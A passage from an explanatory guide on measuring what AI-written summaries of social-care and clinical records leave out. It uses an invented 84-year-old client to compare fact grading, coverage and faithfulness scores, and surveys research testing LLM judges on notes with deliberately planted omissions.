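A strict reading of the criteria could exclude fact 3. Under the guidance, a person's needs must come from an impairment or illness, not from "other circumstantial factors", and a shortage of money is arguably such a factor. But authorities should also consider whether the person has access to food, and they can meet urgent needs before finishing an assessment. An 84-year-old who is going without meals needs help this week, whatever the cause. If the reviewer had described the decision only as "Is she eligible?", the reviewer might have left fact 3 off the list. The description of the decision therefore has to cover everything the manager will use the summary for.

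Fact 4 does not fall under any of the ten outcomes either. It concerns Mrs Bell's emotional wellbeing, and it should prompt someone to ask her about suicide whether or not she qualifies for care. Fact 7 does not affect eligibility, because the authority must decide that without regard to help from carers, but the manager will need it to plan her care.

It is safer to grade a fact as critical if it establishes one of the outcomes, even when other facts would be enough without it. Asking only whether the decision would change if the summary left out that fact alone can miss critical facts. That test works for Mrs Bell's eligibility, because facts 1 and 2 establish one outcome each and she needs two. But if she also could not use the bus at all, she would have three outcomes, and a summary that lost any one of them would still show two. The test would then grade none of the three facts as critical,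 although a summary that lost two of them would make her look ineligible.

### Grading with a written scale

Experts can grade facts by judgement alone or with a written scale. Fox and colleagues wrote a scale for clinical notes that grades each fact by the consequences of an error affecting it. A fact is critical if the error would plausibly lead a competent GP, or the next clinician to read the note, to do something different. It is also critical if the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, even when nothing would change today. A fact is supporting if the error only makes the note a materially weaker record, and any other fact is peripheral. The grader ignores how dramatic the topic is, so a drug allergy mentioned in passing is critical, while a vividly described symptom that has gone away may be peripheral.

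The scale lists "lives alone" as an example of a supporting detail, unless an immediate action depends on it, as might happen at a hospital discharge. Grades also have to suit the type of document. *CARE* (2026), a system for flagging errors in medical summaries, defines "essential" separately for scientific articles and discharge summaries.

Without a written scale, even closely related models disagree about how important a detail is. Fox and colleagues had two successive generations of one model family grade the same 171 consultation details that a note-writer could plausibly get wrong. The models agreed on 66%, but they would have agreed on about 59% by chance, which gives the kappa of 0.177 mentioned earlier. One model was consistently more severe. Of 52 details that the other called supporting, it called 37 critical.

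With the scale, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details, but the models and details had changed too. Fox and colleagues' original design, which matched details across separately written fact lists, is a harder and fairer test. There the scale gave a kappa of between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement. The scale also made the models grade more severely. On 472 details, one model family graded 64% as critical with the scale and 51% without it. Closer agreement does not show that the grades are right, since both graders could be too harsh.

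Clinicians have checked the scale only on small samples. A clinician with no part in the study graded 12 errors from the audit of AI scribes and matched the original grade on 9. A physician on the research team matched it on 16 of 20. Every disagreement was by one grade, which can be the difference between critical and supporting. When they disagreed with the original, the independent clinician always graded lower and the physician always graded higher. They graded different errors, so the results do not show how often two clinicians would agree with each other.

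When their two models gave different grades, Fox and colleagues used the lower one to avoid inflating the severity of their test cases. This is sensible for a benchmark but risky for a service that checks summaries about vulnerable people. One grader might treat Mrs Bell's remark about seeing no point in going on as a sign of suicide risk, while another might attribute it to low spirits. If the service uses the lower grade, a summary can omit the remark and still pass. A service would do better to use the higher grade, or ask a practitioner to decide, and accept some extra false alarms.

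### Where experts and models disagree

*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 36 physician trainees, all medical students or more senior. The trainees answered exam-style questions about patients and labelled each sentence of the case as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant to the answer. The final set had 1,300 cases and included labels only from trainees who had answered correctly. Four models' choices of highly relevant sentences matched the trainees' in 44.9% to 65.9% of cases. The models sometimes focused on an extreme laboratory value unrelated to the question, and sometimes missed a subtle clue.

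These percentages are rough. For three of the models, the researchers used a tool that estimates which sentences an answer depended on, but asked the fourth, GPT-4o, to label the sentences itself. They acknowledge that both methods can be unreliable, and all four models are now old.

The trainees' labels are also a poor guide to what a care summary should keep. The sentences they marked as less relevant often concerned medicines, allergies, travel or social history. That is reasonable in an exam question with one correct diagnosis, but a summary that left out a patient's allergies could be dangerous. Removing the less relevant sentences usually helped the models answer correctly, which suggests the labels were at least partly right. But between 1.6% and 18.5% of the models' correct answers became wrong after the removal, depending on the model and the set of questions. Hao and colleagues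 take this as a sign that the models had relied on irrelevant information. Another possible explanation is that some of the removed sentences were useful.

If a service asked the summarising model which facts are important instead of deciding for itself, the answer would be a poor guide to what the model keeps, according to *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers had 13 models summarise trial abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts at lengths from 200 words down to 10. They assumed that the topics left in a model's shortest summaries were the ones it prioritised. These priorities barely changed from one run to the next. But when the researchers asked models to rate the same topics for importance, the average correlation between the ratings and the summaries was only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

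The human experts in that study did not agree closely either. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for medical trials and 0.16 for astrophysics papers. The researchers suggest that people agree more where there are established conventions for what a summary should contain. If so, care assessors may agree more closely than astrophysicists, because they share a set of legal criteria.

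### Weighting facts by a simulated decision

Instead of asking graders how much a fact matters, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, estimated its effect on a simulated decision. They worked with summaries of what patients had told their doctors. A doctor uses such a summary to draw up a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms. In their method, GPT-4 does the following:

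1. It reads the conversation and lists up to ten possible diagnoses, rating each as probable, possible or unlikely.
2. It lists the separate facts in the conversation.
3. It marks each fact as present in the summary or omitted. Losing part of a fact, such as "severe" in "severe pain", counts as an omission.
4. It sorts the facts by their importance to the list of diagnoses. The penalty for omitting a fact is 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.
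5. For each diagnosis, it groups the facts that support it and the facts that count against it, then divides each group by the bodily process that the facts point to. A fact in a subgroup of n facts has a uniqueness score of 1/n.

The penalty for each omitted fact is its importance score or its highest uniqueness score, whichever is larger. The summary's total is the sum of these penalties:

total = Σ max(i, u₁, …, uₖ)

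Here i is an omitted fact's importance score, and u₁ to uₖ are its uniqueness scores in the subgroups it belongs to.

The uniqueness score penalises leaving out a fact that is the only clue to a condition. Fever and chills both suggest an inflammatory response, so a doctor can manage without one of them. But if the only hint of listeria, a foodborne infection, is that the patient eats iceberg lettuce, that fact is alone in its subgroup. Omitting it gets the full penalty of 1, even if listeria is unlikely.

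In one example, a 49-year-old woman called Stephanie had been tired and dizzy. GPT-4's summary left out her low haemoglobin (scored 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), a trip to Vermont (0.1), two cheeseburgers (0.1), and the fact that she was not short of breath and could lie flat comfortably (0.1). The omissions scored 1.8 in total. The 0.1 for her breathing looks too low, because her doctor would probably want to know that a patient with heart failure and swollen legs was breathing normally.

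The weights made little difference when Schumacher and colleagues compared eight models. The average number of omissions per summary ranged from 3.7 to 9.8, but the average penalty per omission was always between 0.62 and 0.66, and a simple count ranked the models in the same order. The weights are more useful within a single summary, where a reviewer can use them to decide which omission to look at first.

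Three doctors checked the method on 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 on 80.0% of its judgements about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its judgements about importance. The importance figure is less trustworthy, because the doctors saw GPT-4's answers already filled in and only had to change those they disagreed with, whereas they answered the question about missing facts from scratch. On another 51 facts, which all three graded, kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.62 to 0.68 for importance.

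Schumacher and colleagues tested the method only on diagnosis, but an evaluator could replace the diagnoses with the ten care outcomes. Mrs Bell's case shows why the subgroups would matter. Facts 2 and 3 both concern nutrition, so if the evaluator grouped facts only by outcome, each would have a uniqueness score of 0.5, as though either could replace the other. But a carer who cooks for Mrs Bell would not solve the problem if there were no food in the house. Grouping the facts by cause as well would give each a score of 1.

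The main weakness is that a model is used to identify which facts affect the decision. If a model treats money troubles as irrelevant to care, it may leave them out of the summary, and the same model would then penalise the omission only lightly as an evaluator. A person should at least check the weights for the kinds of fact that matter most to the service.

### Learning from past summaries

Developers can also infer which facts matter from summaries that professionals have already written, assuming those writers kept the important ones. However, *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) reports that only 18.8% of 33,522 facts in physicians' discharge summaries had identifiable support in the earlier record. Much of what the physicians wrote was therefore not selected from that record. Also, most discharge summaries in the 2007 review did not mention pending tests,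 so a model trained on similar summaries might learn to leave such tests out.

### Who should write the list

The list should come from someone who makes this kind of decision and has no stake in how well the summariser scores. A model can prepare a first draft. When Fox and colleagues had a model extract facts from consultations that already had handwritten lists, it recovered 646 of 650 facts. It also found 13 important facts missing from the handwritten lists, mostly safety advice and relevant negative findings. It did worse on real recordings. The first version produced lists with serious faults for 19 of 57 consultations, partly because it turned garbled speech into definite facts and included small talk. After several corrections, Fox and colleagues had to discard only four. Care notes can be messy too, so a practitioner should check a model's draft against the record.

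The person in the record should also have a say in which facts the summary keeps. The *Care and support statutory guidance* requires authorities to involve people in their own assessments because "they are best placed to judge their own wellbeing". Mrs Bell, for example, might explain that all her friends were in her choir, and that losing touch with them has been the worst part of the past year. The choir would then bear on her relationships and deserve a higher grade, although a reviewer without her explanation would see no reason to keep it in the summary. Similarly, a nearby chess club became part of John's support plan because it mattered to him.

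The reviewer could ask Mrs Bell what she most wants the manager to know. If she has substantial difficulty taking part, a suitable friend or relative can help, and if there isn't one, the authority must appoint an independent advocate. If she mentions something missing from the notes, the social worker should add it. Authorities must give people a record of their assessment, which is another chance to catch such gaps.

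Mrs Bell's view should be able to raise a fact's grade, but it should not by itself lower the grade of a fact that affects her safety. She may play down skipping meals because she is ashamed of it. If she does not want the social worker to pass something on, the two of them should discuss that openly rather than let it depend on what a model happens to leave out.

### When the list asks too much

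A thorough list of facts can include more than any good summary contains, especially when a model writes the list. Fox and colleagues found that their model listed an average of 42.4 facts per consultation, compared with 24.1 in the handwritten lists. They then had a model separate the core facts, without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient, from the contextual ones. This left an average of between 24.8 and 32.6 core facts, depending on where the consultations came from.

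Grading facts by severity does not shorten the list much if a summary must include everything above peripheral. Of the 613 facts that Fox and colleagues graded, 166 were critical, 393 supporting and 54 peripheral. A reviewer should therefore require only the critical facts and treat the supporting ones as desirable.

A practitioner can test whether keeping every critical fact is realistic by trying to fit them all into a summary of the permitted length. Mrs Bell's four facts take 46 words: "Mrs Bell's arthritis has caused two falls in the bath in the past month and makes cooking so painful that she often gives up. She also skips meals about three days a week for lack of money, and says she sees no point in going on." A care file that spans twenty years may contain dozens of critical facts, too many to fit into one paragraph. If they really are critical, the service should allow a longer summary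 instead of cutting the list.

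## Scoring how much of the record survives

With a graded fact list, a reviewer can calculate how much of the record a summary conveys. Many published scores for summaries measure something else, namely whether the summary's own statements are true to its source. Researchers call this faithfulness:

faithfulness = claims in the summary that the source record supports ÷ all claims in the summary

An omitted fact is not one of the summary's claims, so it affects neither number in this fraction. A summary that consisted only of the sentence "Mrs Bell lives alone" would have a faithfulness of 1.00. Coverage starts from the record instead:

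coverage = listed facts that the summary conveys ÷ all listed facts

In computer science terms, faithfulness is a kind of precision and coverage is a kind of recall. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use a version of recall in which important facts count for more:

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the summary conveys fact i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the fact's weight. Jafari and colleagues studied long answers to questions, not summaries of records. They had a language model rate each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. A service that has already graded its facts can use those grades as weights, for example 3 for a critical fact, 2 for a supporting one and 1 for a peripheral one.

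### Scoring a summary of Mrs Bell's notes

Suppose a model summarises the notes on Mrs Bell, the invented 84-year-old, as follows:

"Mrs Bell lives alone and has been on the same street since 1971. Her arthritis has caused two falls in the bath in the past month and makes cooking so painful that she often gives up. A neighbour does her shopping on Fridays. She finds the bus tiring and now goes to her lunch club every other week. She sang in the church choir for thirty years. The social worker arrived ten minutes late because of roadworks."

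Everything in the summary is true, and it conveys eight of the ten listed facts. It omits two critical facts: Mrs Bell skips meals because she cannot afford food, and she told the social worker that she sees no point in going on.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Every claim has support in the notes | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 8 of 10 facts | 0.80 |
| Weighted coverage (3/2/1) | 15 of 21 points | 0.71 |
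| Coverage of critical facts | 2 of 4 facts | 0.50 |

The manager would probably still find Mrs Bell eligible for care, because her falls and her trouble with cooking establish two outcomes. But the manager would not know that she needs food this week, or that someone should ask her about suicide.

Weighting helps, but it can still give a dangerous summary the same score as a safer one. A second summary might keep all the critical and peripheral facts but omit the three supporting ones. Its weighted coverage would also be 15 of 21, or 0.71, but its plain coverage would be 0.70, compared with 0.80 for the first summary. Plain coverage therefore gives the more dangerous summary the higher score. The reviewer would have to give each critical fact a weight of at least 10 for the loss of one to lower the score more than the loss of all six lesser facts.

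It is simpler to report critical facts separately and fail any summary that omits one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to score medical answers, similarly recommends that an omission that threatens safety should cap the total score, however good the rest of the answer is. It cites work by Ismail and colleagues in which models did well on administrative and communication points but often left out the need for emergency help. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has a similar rule in its five-point scale, where an answer scores 2 if it omits one critical component and so materially weakens or changes the conclusion.

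A model can get a perfect coverage score by copying out the whole record. Longer summaries also tend to score higher. In one of Jafari and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Gemini covered slightly more of the facts (44.4% against 42.6%), but the evidence supported a smaller share of its claims (28.6% against 38.6%). Reviewers should therefore compare coverage only between summaries written to the same word limit.

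### Scores from before 2024

ROUGE, for many years the most widely used score for summaries, measures what share of the words, or short runs of words, in a human-written reference summary also appear in the summary being scored. An omission lowers the score only if the reference contains the missing fact, and then only in proportion to how many of the reference's words state that fact.

The 46-word summary of Mrs Bell's four critical facts, given earlier, can serve as a reference. A model's summary that reproduces it but drops the final clause, "and says she sees no point in going on", keeps 37 of the 46 words and scores 0.80. Replacing that clause with "and has lost the will to live" preserves the fact but scores only 0.83. Changing "no point" to "the point" reverses her meaning but scores 0.98.

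The Pyramid method scores summaries by meaning instead of wording. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduced it on the principle that no single best summary exists. According to *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018), several people write reference summaries, and annotators divide these into small units of meaning. Each unit's weight is the number of references that contain it. To score a new summary, the annotators add up the weights of its units and divide by the highest total possible for a summary with that many units.

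Suppose four social workers summarise Mrs Bell's notes. All four mention the falls and the cooking, two mention the skipped meals, and one mentions Mrs Bell's remark that she sees no point in going on. Each unit is weighted by the number of social workers who mention it, so the weights are 4, 4, 2 and 1. A model's summary that contains only the falls and the cooking scores 8 out of a possible 8, because the formula compares it with the best summary of two units. The method also assumes that the units mentioned most often are the most important, so the most worrying remark gets the lowest weight if three of the four social workers overlook it.

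*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) scores a summary using questions, without a reference summary. The system generates questions from the source, using its names and nouns as the answers, and checks whether another model can answer them from the summary. An omission should leave some questions unanswerable, so it can lower the score. But the recall part of the score tests only whether the summary offers an answer, not whether the answer is right. The system also learned which questions matter from summaries written by news editors, and Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that importance depends on the reader, since a buyer and a seller may want different things from the same contract.

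The final QuestEval score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two. A precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50 give a score of 0.67, as do the same values reversed, so a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether the summary invented things or left them out. Precision and recall are more informative when reported separately. In tests on news summaries, recall had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings of how well a summary had selected important content, compared with 0.22 for precision. For factual consistency, precision had the higher correlation, at 0.47 compared with 0.31 for recall.

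SummaC and FActScore cannot detect omissions. SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences and tests whether the source supports the summary, using a model trained to judge entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). FActScore splits a text into "atomic" facts, each a single claim, and calculates the share that a reliable source supports. Both measure faithfulness, so both would give Mrs Bell's summary full marks if they worked perfectly.

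One attempt to add recall to this approach sets a target number of facts, K. The score is the number of supported facts divided by K, capped at 1. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out that a suitable K is hard to choose and that the score does not identify the missing facts. With a target of eight, Mrs Bell's summary would score 1.00, because the choir and the roadworks count as much as the meals.

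### Scoring against a list of facts

More recent methods check a summary against a list of key facts, much as a human reviewer would. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a summary and a list of key facts, and asked it whether a reader could infer each fact from the summary and, if so, from which sentences. The completeness score is the share of key facts that pass, which is the same as plain coverage.

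On summaries of news articles, this score had a correlation of 0.69 with human annotators' measure of completeness. The correlation fell to 0.57 when GPT-4 also wrote the list of facts. It was 0.48 for ROUGE-1, which counts single words, and 0.31 for G-Eval, in which GPT-4 gives the summary an overall mark. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the human measure was also a share of key facts from the same human-written list, while the G-Eval mark was for coherence rather than completeness. However, Song and colleagues found that their method kept its lead after they rewrote G-Eval's instructions to ask about completeness.

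Other evidence suggests an overall score is a poor substitute for a list. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, automatic completeness scores were spread roughly evenly across answers that clinicians had labelled as having no, minor or severe omissions.

The largest recent benchmark of this kind is by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. They had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, including medical consultations and long meetings, and scored all 50,400 summaries for completeness and faithfulness. The overall faithfulness scores all fell between 91.0% and 96.4%. Completeness ranged from 42.2% to 81.7%. Three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 show how little one score reveals about the other:

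| Model | Medical: completeness | Medical: faithfulness | Meetings: completeness | Meetings: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.2% | 96.5% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 96.5% | 36.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 96.4% | 27.6% | 97.3% |

A hospital that compared these models on faithfulness alone would see no reason to pay for the largest one, although the smallest omitted more than four times as many key facts from consultations as the largest did. All three models omitted more from the meetings, which were about ten times as long as the consultations, but their summaries were slightly more faithful. Care files are longer still, so a high faithfulness score is a very poor guide to how much of a file has survived.

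A buyer who chooses between models by faithfulness could end up with the less complete one. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning version was more complete (68.9% against 59.8%) but slightly less faithful (93.9% against 95.3%).

A low score may partly mean that the summary was brief, because the models were told only to summarise the conversation, without a purpose or a length. All key facts also counted equally. Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts and then reviewed its own list, and people re-examined only the facts it had rejected on review, so they couldn't restore any fact it had never listed. The scores are good evidence about differences between models, but a care manager can't use them to judge how often a summary lacks something critical.

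*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) addresses part of this problem by using different categories for each type of text when a model lists the key facts. Benchmarks that grade each point by importance come closer to what a service needs. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) scored three models on clinical tasks against weighted, expert-written criteria. The models met between 87.5% and 100% of the criteria for following instructions on format and style, but only 28.5% to 44.8% of those for reasoning and safety. The tasks required clinical judgement as well as summarising, so the gap is not an omission rate. But it does show why a reviewer who judges a fluent, well-organised note by overall impression may be too easily satisfied.

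### Why a professional's summary is a poor answer key

ROUGE and many later scores use a professional's summary as the correct answer. Any fact that appears in the professional's summary but not in the model's counts as an omission, which is fair only if the professional's summary is complete and accurate.

Fox and colleagues, whose audit of 53 British consultation notes was described earlier, also audited 45 American notes from a second public collection of simulated consultations. Every note in both collections differed from its transcript in important ways, with an average of 10.7 important discrepancies per British note and 7.1 per American note. More than half of these discrepancies were missing facts, about 5.8 per British note and 4.1 per American note. If a researcher scored a model's summaries against these notes, a model that omitted the same facts would lose no marks, and one that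 included them would get no credit.

These findings don't establish that all 98 notes were bad, because a single model did the auditing, to a strict standard, and the British notes are short case summaries by design. On the written severity scale, 345 of the 1,030 British discrepancies were critical, as were 143 of the 703 American ones. Even if the auditor was too harsh in half of the critical ratings, the average British note would still have about three critical discrepancies. The notes were also hard to repair. Fox and colleagues made an average of 18.7 corrections to each British note and 15.7 to each American one, and 17 of the 98 still failed the final check.

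Zhou and colleagues also found omissions when they scored human-written summaries against their own lists of key facts. For medical conversations, some of them from the same two collections, the human summaries covered 81.8% of the key facts, more than most of the models, though not more than GPT-5. An average consultation had about 21 key facts, so a typical human summary left out about four. Across all six types of conversation, human summaries covered only 39.1%, less than the weakest model. Many were sparse or followed the conventions of a particular dataset, so the figure is not a fair measure of what people can do.

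A professional's summary can also contain facts that the model had no way of knowing, and counting them lowers the model's score. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* found identifiable support in the earlier notes for only 6,301 of the 33,522 facts in physicians' discharge summaries, or 18.8%. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, conveyed 7.8% of all the facts (2,607) but 33.2% of the supported ones (2,091). The second figure is still low, but it covers only facts the model could have found in the notes. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that looks for the longest matching sequence of words, correlated more strongly with agreement on unsupported facts than with agreement on supported ones.

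Using several reference summaries reduces the dependence on any one writer. Scialom and colleagues report a correlation between ROUGE-1 and human ratings of content selection of 0.36 with eleven references and 0.19 with one. However, few local authorities could ask eleven social workers to summarise the same file. An existing summary is better used to check the fact list. If a social worker mentioned something that the list lacks, the reviewer can look for it in the record and add it.

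### Facts that survive in part

So far, each fact has been either present or missing, but a summary often keeps a fact and loses the detail that made it important. Suppose another summary says that Mrs Bell "has a history of falls, finds cooking difficult, sometimes misses meals and has been feeling low".

| Fact in the notes | Wording in the summary | What the reader does not learn |
|---|---|---|
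| Arthritis has caused two falls in the bath in the past month | "has a history of falls" | How many, where, why and how recently |
| Arthritis makes cooking so painful that she often gives up | "finds cooking difficult" | That it hurts, and that she often gives up |
| She skips meals about three days a week because she cannot afford food | "sometimes misses meals" | How often, and that she has no money for food |
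| She sees no point in going on | "has been feeling low" | That she may be at risk of suicide |

The faithfulness score does not reveal the problem, because the notes support all of these vaguer statements. The coverage score may not reveal it either. A lenient reviewer who looks only for each topic will find all four and give the summary 1.00 for critical facts, while a strict reviewer who requires every important detail will give it 0. Giving half a point for each partial fact produces 0.50, the same score as the first summary, which kept two critical facts in full and omitted the other two.

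It is therefore better to report how many critical facts the summary conveyed fully, partly and not at all than to combine the counts into one number. Fox and colleagues used three grades to record how well a fact survived in a note. An explicit mention states the fact in plain clinical terms, a paraphrase states it in other words, and a partial mention loses a defining detail, such as a dose, the side of the body, an expression of doubt or the part that calls for action. They deliberately had no grade for facts that a reader could only infer. A reviewer of care summaries could give full credit for the first two grades and list partial mentions separately.

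The reviewer should also write down in advance which details of each critical fact have to survive. For Mrs Bell's falls, these might be "more than one, recent, in the bath". The summary "she has fallen twice lately while bathing" would then pass, even though it does not mention the past month. "A history of falls" would fail, because it could describe someone who last fell in 2019. Lost timing is easy to overlook because the summary still mentions the event. The opposite mistake is to present a problem that ended years ago as current.

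Doubt that becomes certainty needs a separate check. Suppose a neighbour told the social worker that Mrs Bell's nephew might be taking her money. A summary that says "her nephew is taking her money" turns a suspicion into an accusation. Unlike softening, this should lower a strict faithfulness score, because the notes do not support the stronger claim. But a reviewer who checks only whether the topic appears will count the fact as covered. If the summary instead says that the nephew "is involved in her finances", it omits the concern, though the statement may still be true.

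Clinicians also turn doubt into certainty. Fox and colleagues counted 163 examples in the 98 notes, and judged 93 of them serious enough to affect how someone understood or managed the case. Automatic summaries may be especially likely to drop informal expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened versions and found that summarising removed conversational hedges and made formal expressions of uncertainty relatively more prominent. If the same happens with care notes, a summary is more likely to drop "I suppose he might have pushed me" than "the cause of the injury is uncertain".

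*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes two questions that a reviewer could adapt. The first is whether the summary preserves the certainty and status of what people said, so that a suggestion or tentative plan does not become a decision. The second covers negations, conditions, qualifiers and exceptions. The paper also shows that such checks are sensitive to wording. One round of revisions changed the standard for a claim from "a reasonable reading" of the conversation to "clearly implied" by it, and allowed less room for interpretation. Afterwards, the share of sound summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%.

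Even with written rules, reviewers will disagree about fragments. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from each of 126 notes, then had two models check whether it was gone. The models disagreed on 22 notes, typically because one counted a surviving fragment as a mention and the other did not. Reviewers should read the whole summary before they mark a fact as missing, since about a third of the facts in the notes that Fox and colleagues examined appeared in more than one place. If two reviewers still can't agree whether a critical fact has survived, it is safer to mark it as partial and have someone rewrite the sentence, because a care manager with less time and no fact list could easily miss it.

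## Testing an automatic checker with planted omissions

To measure a checker's detection rate, testers need summaries with known omissions. They can make these by deleting one fact from a complete summary and keeping the intact copy for comparison. Fox and colleagues used this method to test LLM judges on clinical notes. The judges were good at detecting added or altered content, but most did little better than chance at detecting deletions.

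### Making a note with one known gap

The consultations were British mock GP appointments with actors as patients, simulated American appointments, and scenarios that the researchers wrote. A language model listed the facts in each transcript. The clinicians' notes had too many gaps to serve as complete notes, so a model first used the list to fill the gaps. The researchers then deleted one fact from each note.

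Planting omissions was harder than it sounds, because clinical notes often contain the same fact more than once. Of the 1,791 listed facts that Fox and colleagues located in the repaired notes, 574 appeared in more than one place. The proportion was higher among critical details that a note-writer could plausibly get wrong, at 80 of 155.

The researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from each of 126 notes, but only 71 notes passed the two-model check described earlier. Of the 55 that failed, 29 still contained some trace of the fact and 28 no longer read naturally, with some failing for both reasons. In one earlier attempt, a trace of a deleted examination finding remained in the doctor's conclusion that the problem came from the chest wall. Some of the targets were also too broad. For example, "Past surgical and medical history" covers several facts, and deleting all of them can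 damage the rest of the note.

Because complete removal often failed, Fox and colleagues also made notes that deliberately kept part of the fact. Mrs Bell's case can illustrate the three levels. Suppose a complete summary says under "Wellbeing" that she sees no point in going on, and repeats this under "Next steps" as the reason to ask her about suicide.

| What survives | What Mrs Bell's summary would still say | Omissions tested |
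|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither statement | 150 |
| A fragment | "Ask about her mood" | 86 |
| A restatement | The full statement under "Next steps" only | 57 |

The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and a complete version of the same note. Five pairs came from consultations that the researchers had used to develop a prompt, so the main tests used the other 495. Of these, 293 had an omission and 202 had an addition or alteration. Many pairs shared the same complete note, so there were only 112 different complete notes for measuring false alarms.

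All 202 additions and alterations came from an earlier version of the set, while most of the omissions were new, so a difference in how the researchers built the two groups could have affected the comparison. But when they kept only the new omissions, the gap between the two kinds of error widened slightly.

### How eight judges performed

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, which combined three choices. They asked the judge whether the transcript supported everything in the note, and in half the designs they also asked whether anything important was missing. The judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once or asked it eight times and combined the answers. All eight designs used the same model from the GPT family, which answered without extra reasoning.

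The first test checked whether the judge gave a flawed note a worse score than the same note without the flaw. A tie counted as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

This test is easier than real work, because a hospital with a flawed note has no perfect copy to compare it with. The second test therefore gave the judge one note at a time and measured its detection and false-alarm rates. The table shows three of the eight designs and two other judges that the researchers tested.

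| Judge | Ranking: added or altered content | Ranking: omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| The researchers' own commercial judge | 0.89 | 0.52 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
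| A prompt written by hand to find omissions | 0.75 | 0.64 | 8.4% | 2.7% |

Fox and colleagues called detection usable if the detection rate clearly exceeded the false-alarm rate and no more than 10% of sound notes triggered an alarm. None of the eight designs met this standard. The handwritten prompt detected omissions at a rate clearly above its false-alarm rate, but it found only about one in twelve.

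The best of the eight designs correctly ranked 69% of the complete removals, 61% of those that left a fragment and 53% of those that left a restatement, which is close to chance. Whether the last group should count as failures depends on whether readers look beyond one heading, because in 55 of the 61 restatement pairs the surviving mention was under a different heading from the deleted one.

The result for added and altered content also held on errors that the researchers had not created themselves. On a separate collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, the best design ranked 83% of the pairs correctly. That collection has no omissions, so nobody has yet tested the result for omissions against independent labels.

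### Attempts to improve the prompt

Each of the three design choices improved the ranking of omissions by about 0.04 or 0.05 on average, but on single notes they mostly changed how often the judge flagged anything. For example, adding completeness to the simplest yes-or-no prompt raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3% and false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%.

The commercial judge's original prompt included the statement that "omissions are NOT errors", so Fox and colleagues tested changes to the wording. Deleting that instruction lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. Even with the added instruction, the judge missed about three omissions in four. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts, which was above the researchers' limit. Any service that uses a general-purpose judge should still check whether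 its prompt contains an instruction to ignore missing facts.

The researchers then used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, tests each version and keeps the ones that score better. In the main experiment, GEPA's best version of one judge prompt ranked omissions 7.3 percentage points better than the original on the 20 consultations used to choose between versions. On 47 consultations that GEPA had not used, the gain was 0.4 points. Anyone who tunes a checker on a few dozen of their own records could similarly overestimate the improvement unless they keep some records back for a final test.

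A reasoning budget, which lets the model write out its working before it answers, helped more. On 151 pairs from those 47 consultations, it raised the plain completeness judge's score for ranking omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. It barely helped the handwritten prompt, whose score went from 0.64 to 0.65. Ranking of added and altered content also improved, so reasoning did not close the gap between the two kinds of error.

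The largest gain, from 0.55 to 0.67, was for a prompt that GEPA had written in an earlier experiment. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. During the search, the judge had no reasoning budget and could write only a short answer, so it did not have room to list the facts. As a result, the researchers nearly discarded one of their two best checkers.

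### Why missing text is hard to notice

The same weakness appears in a much simpler task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked which were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. An ordinary program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions.

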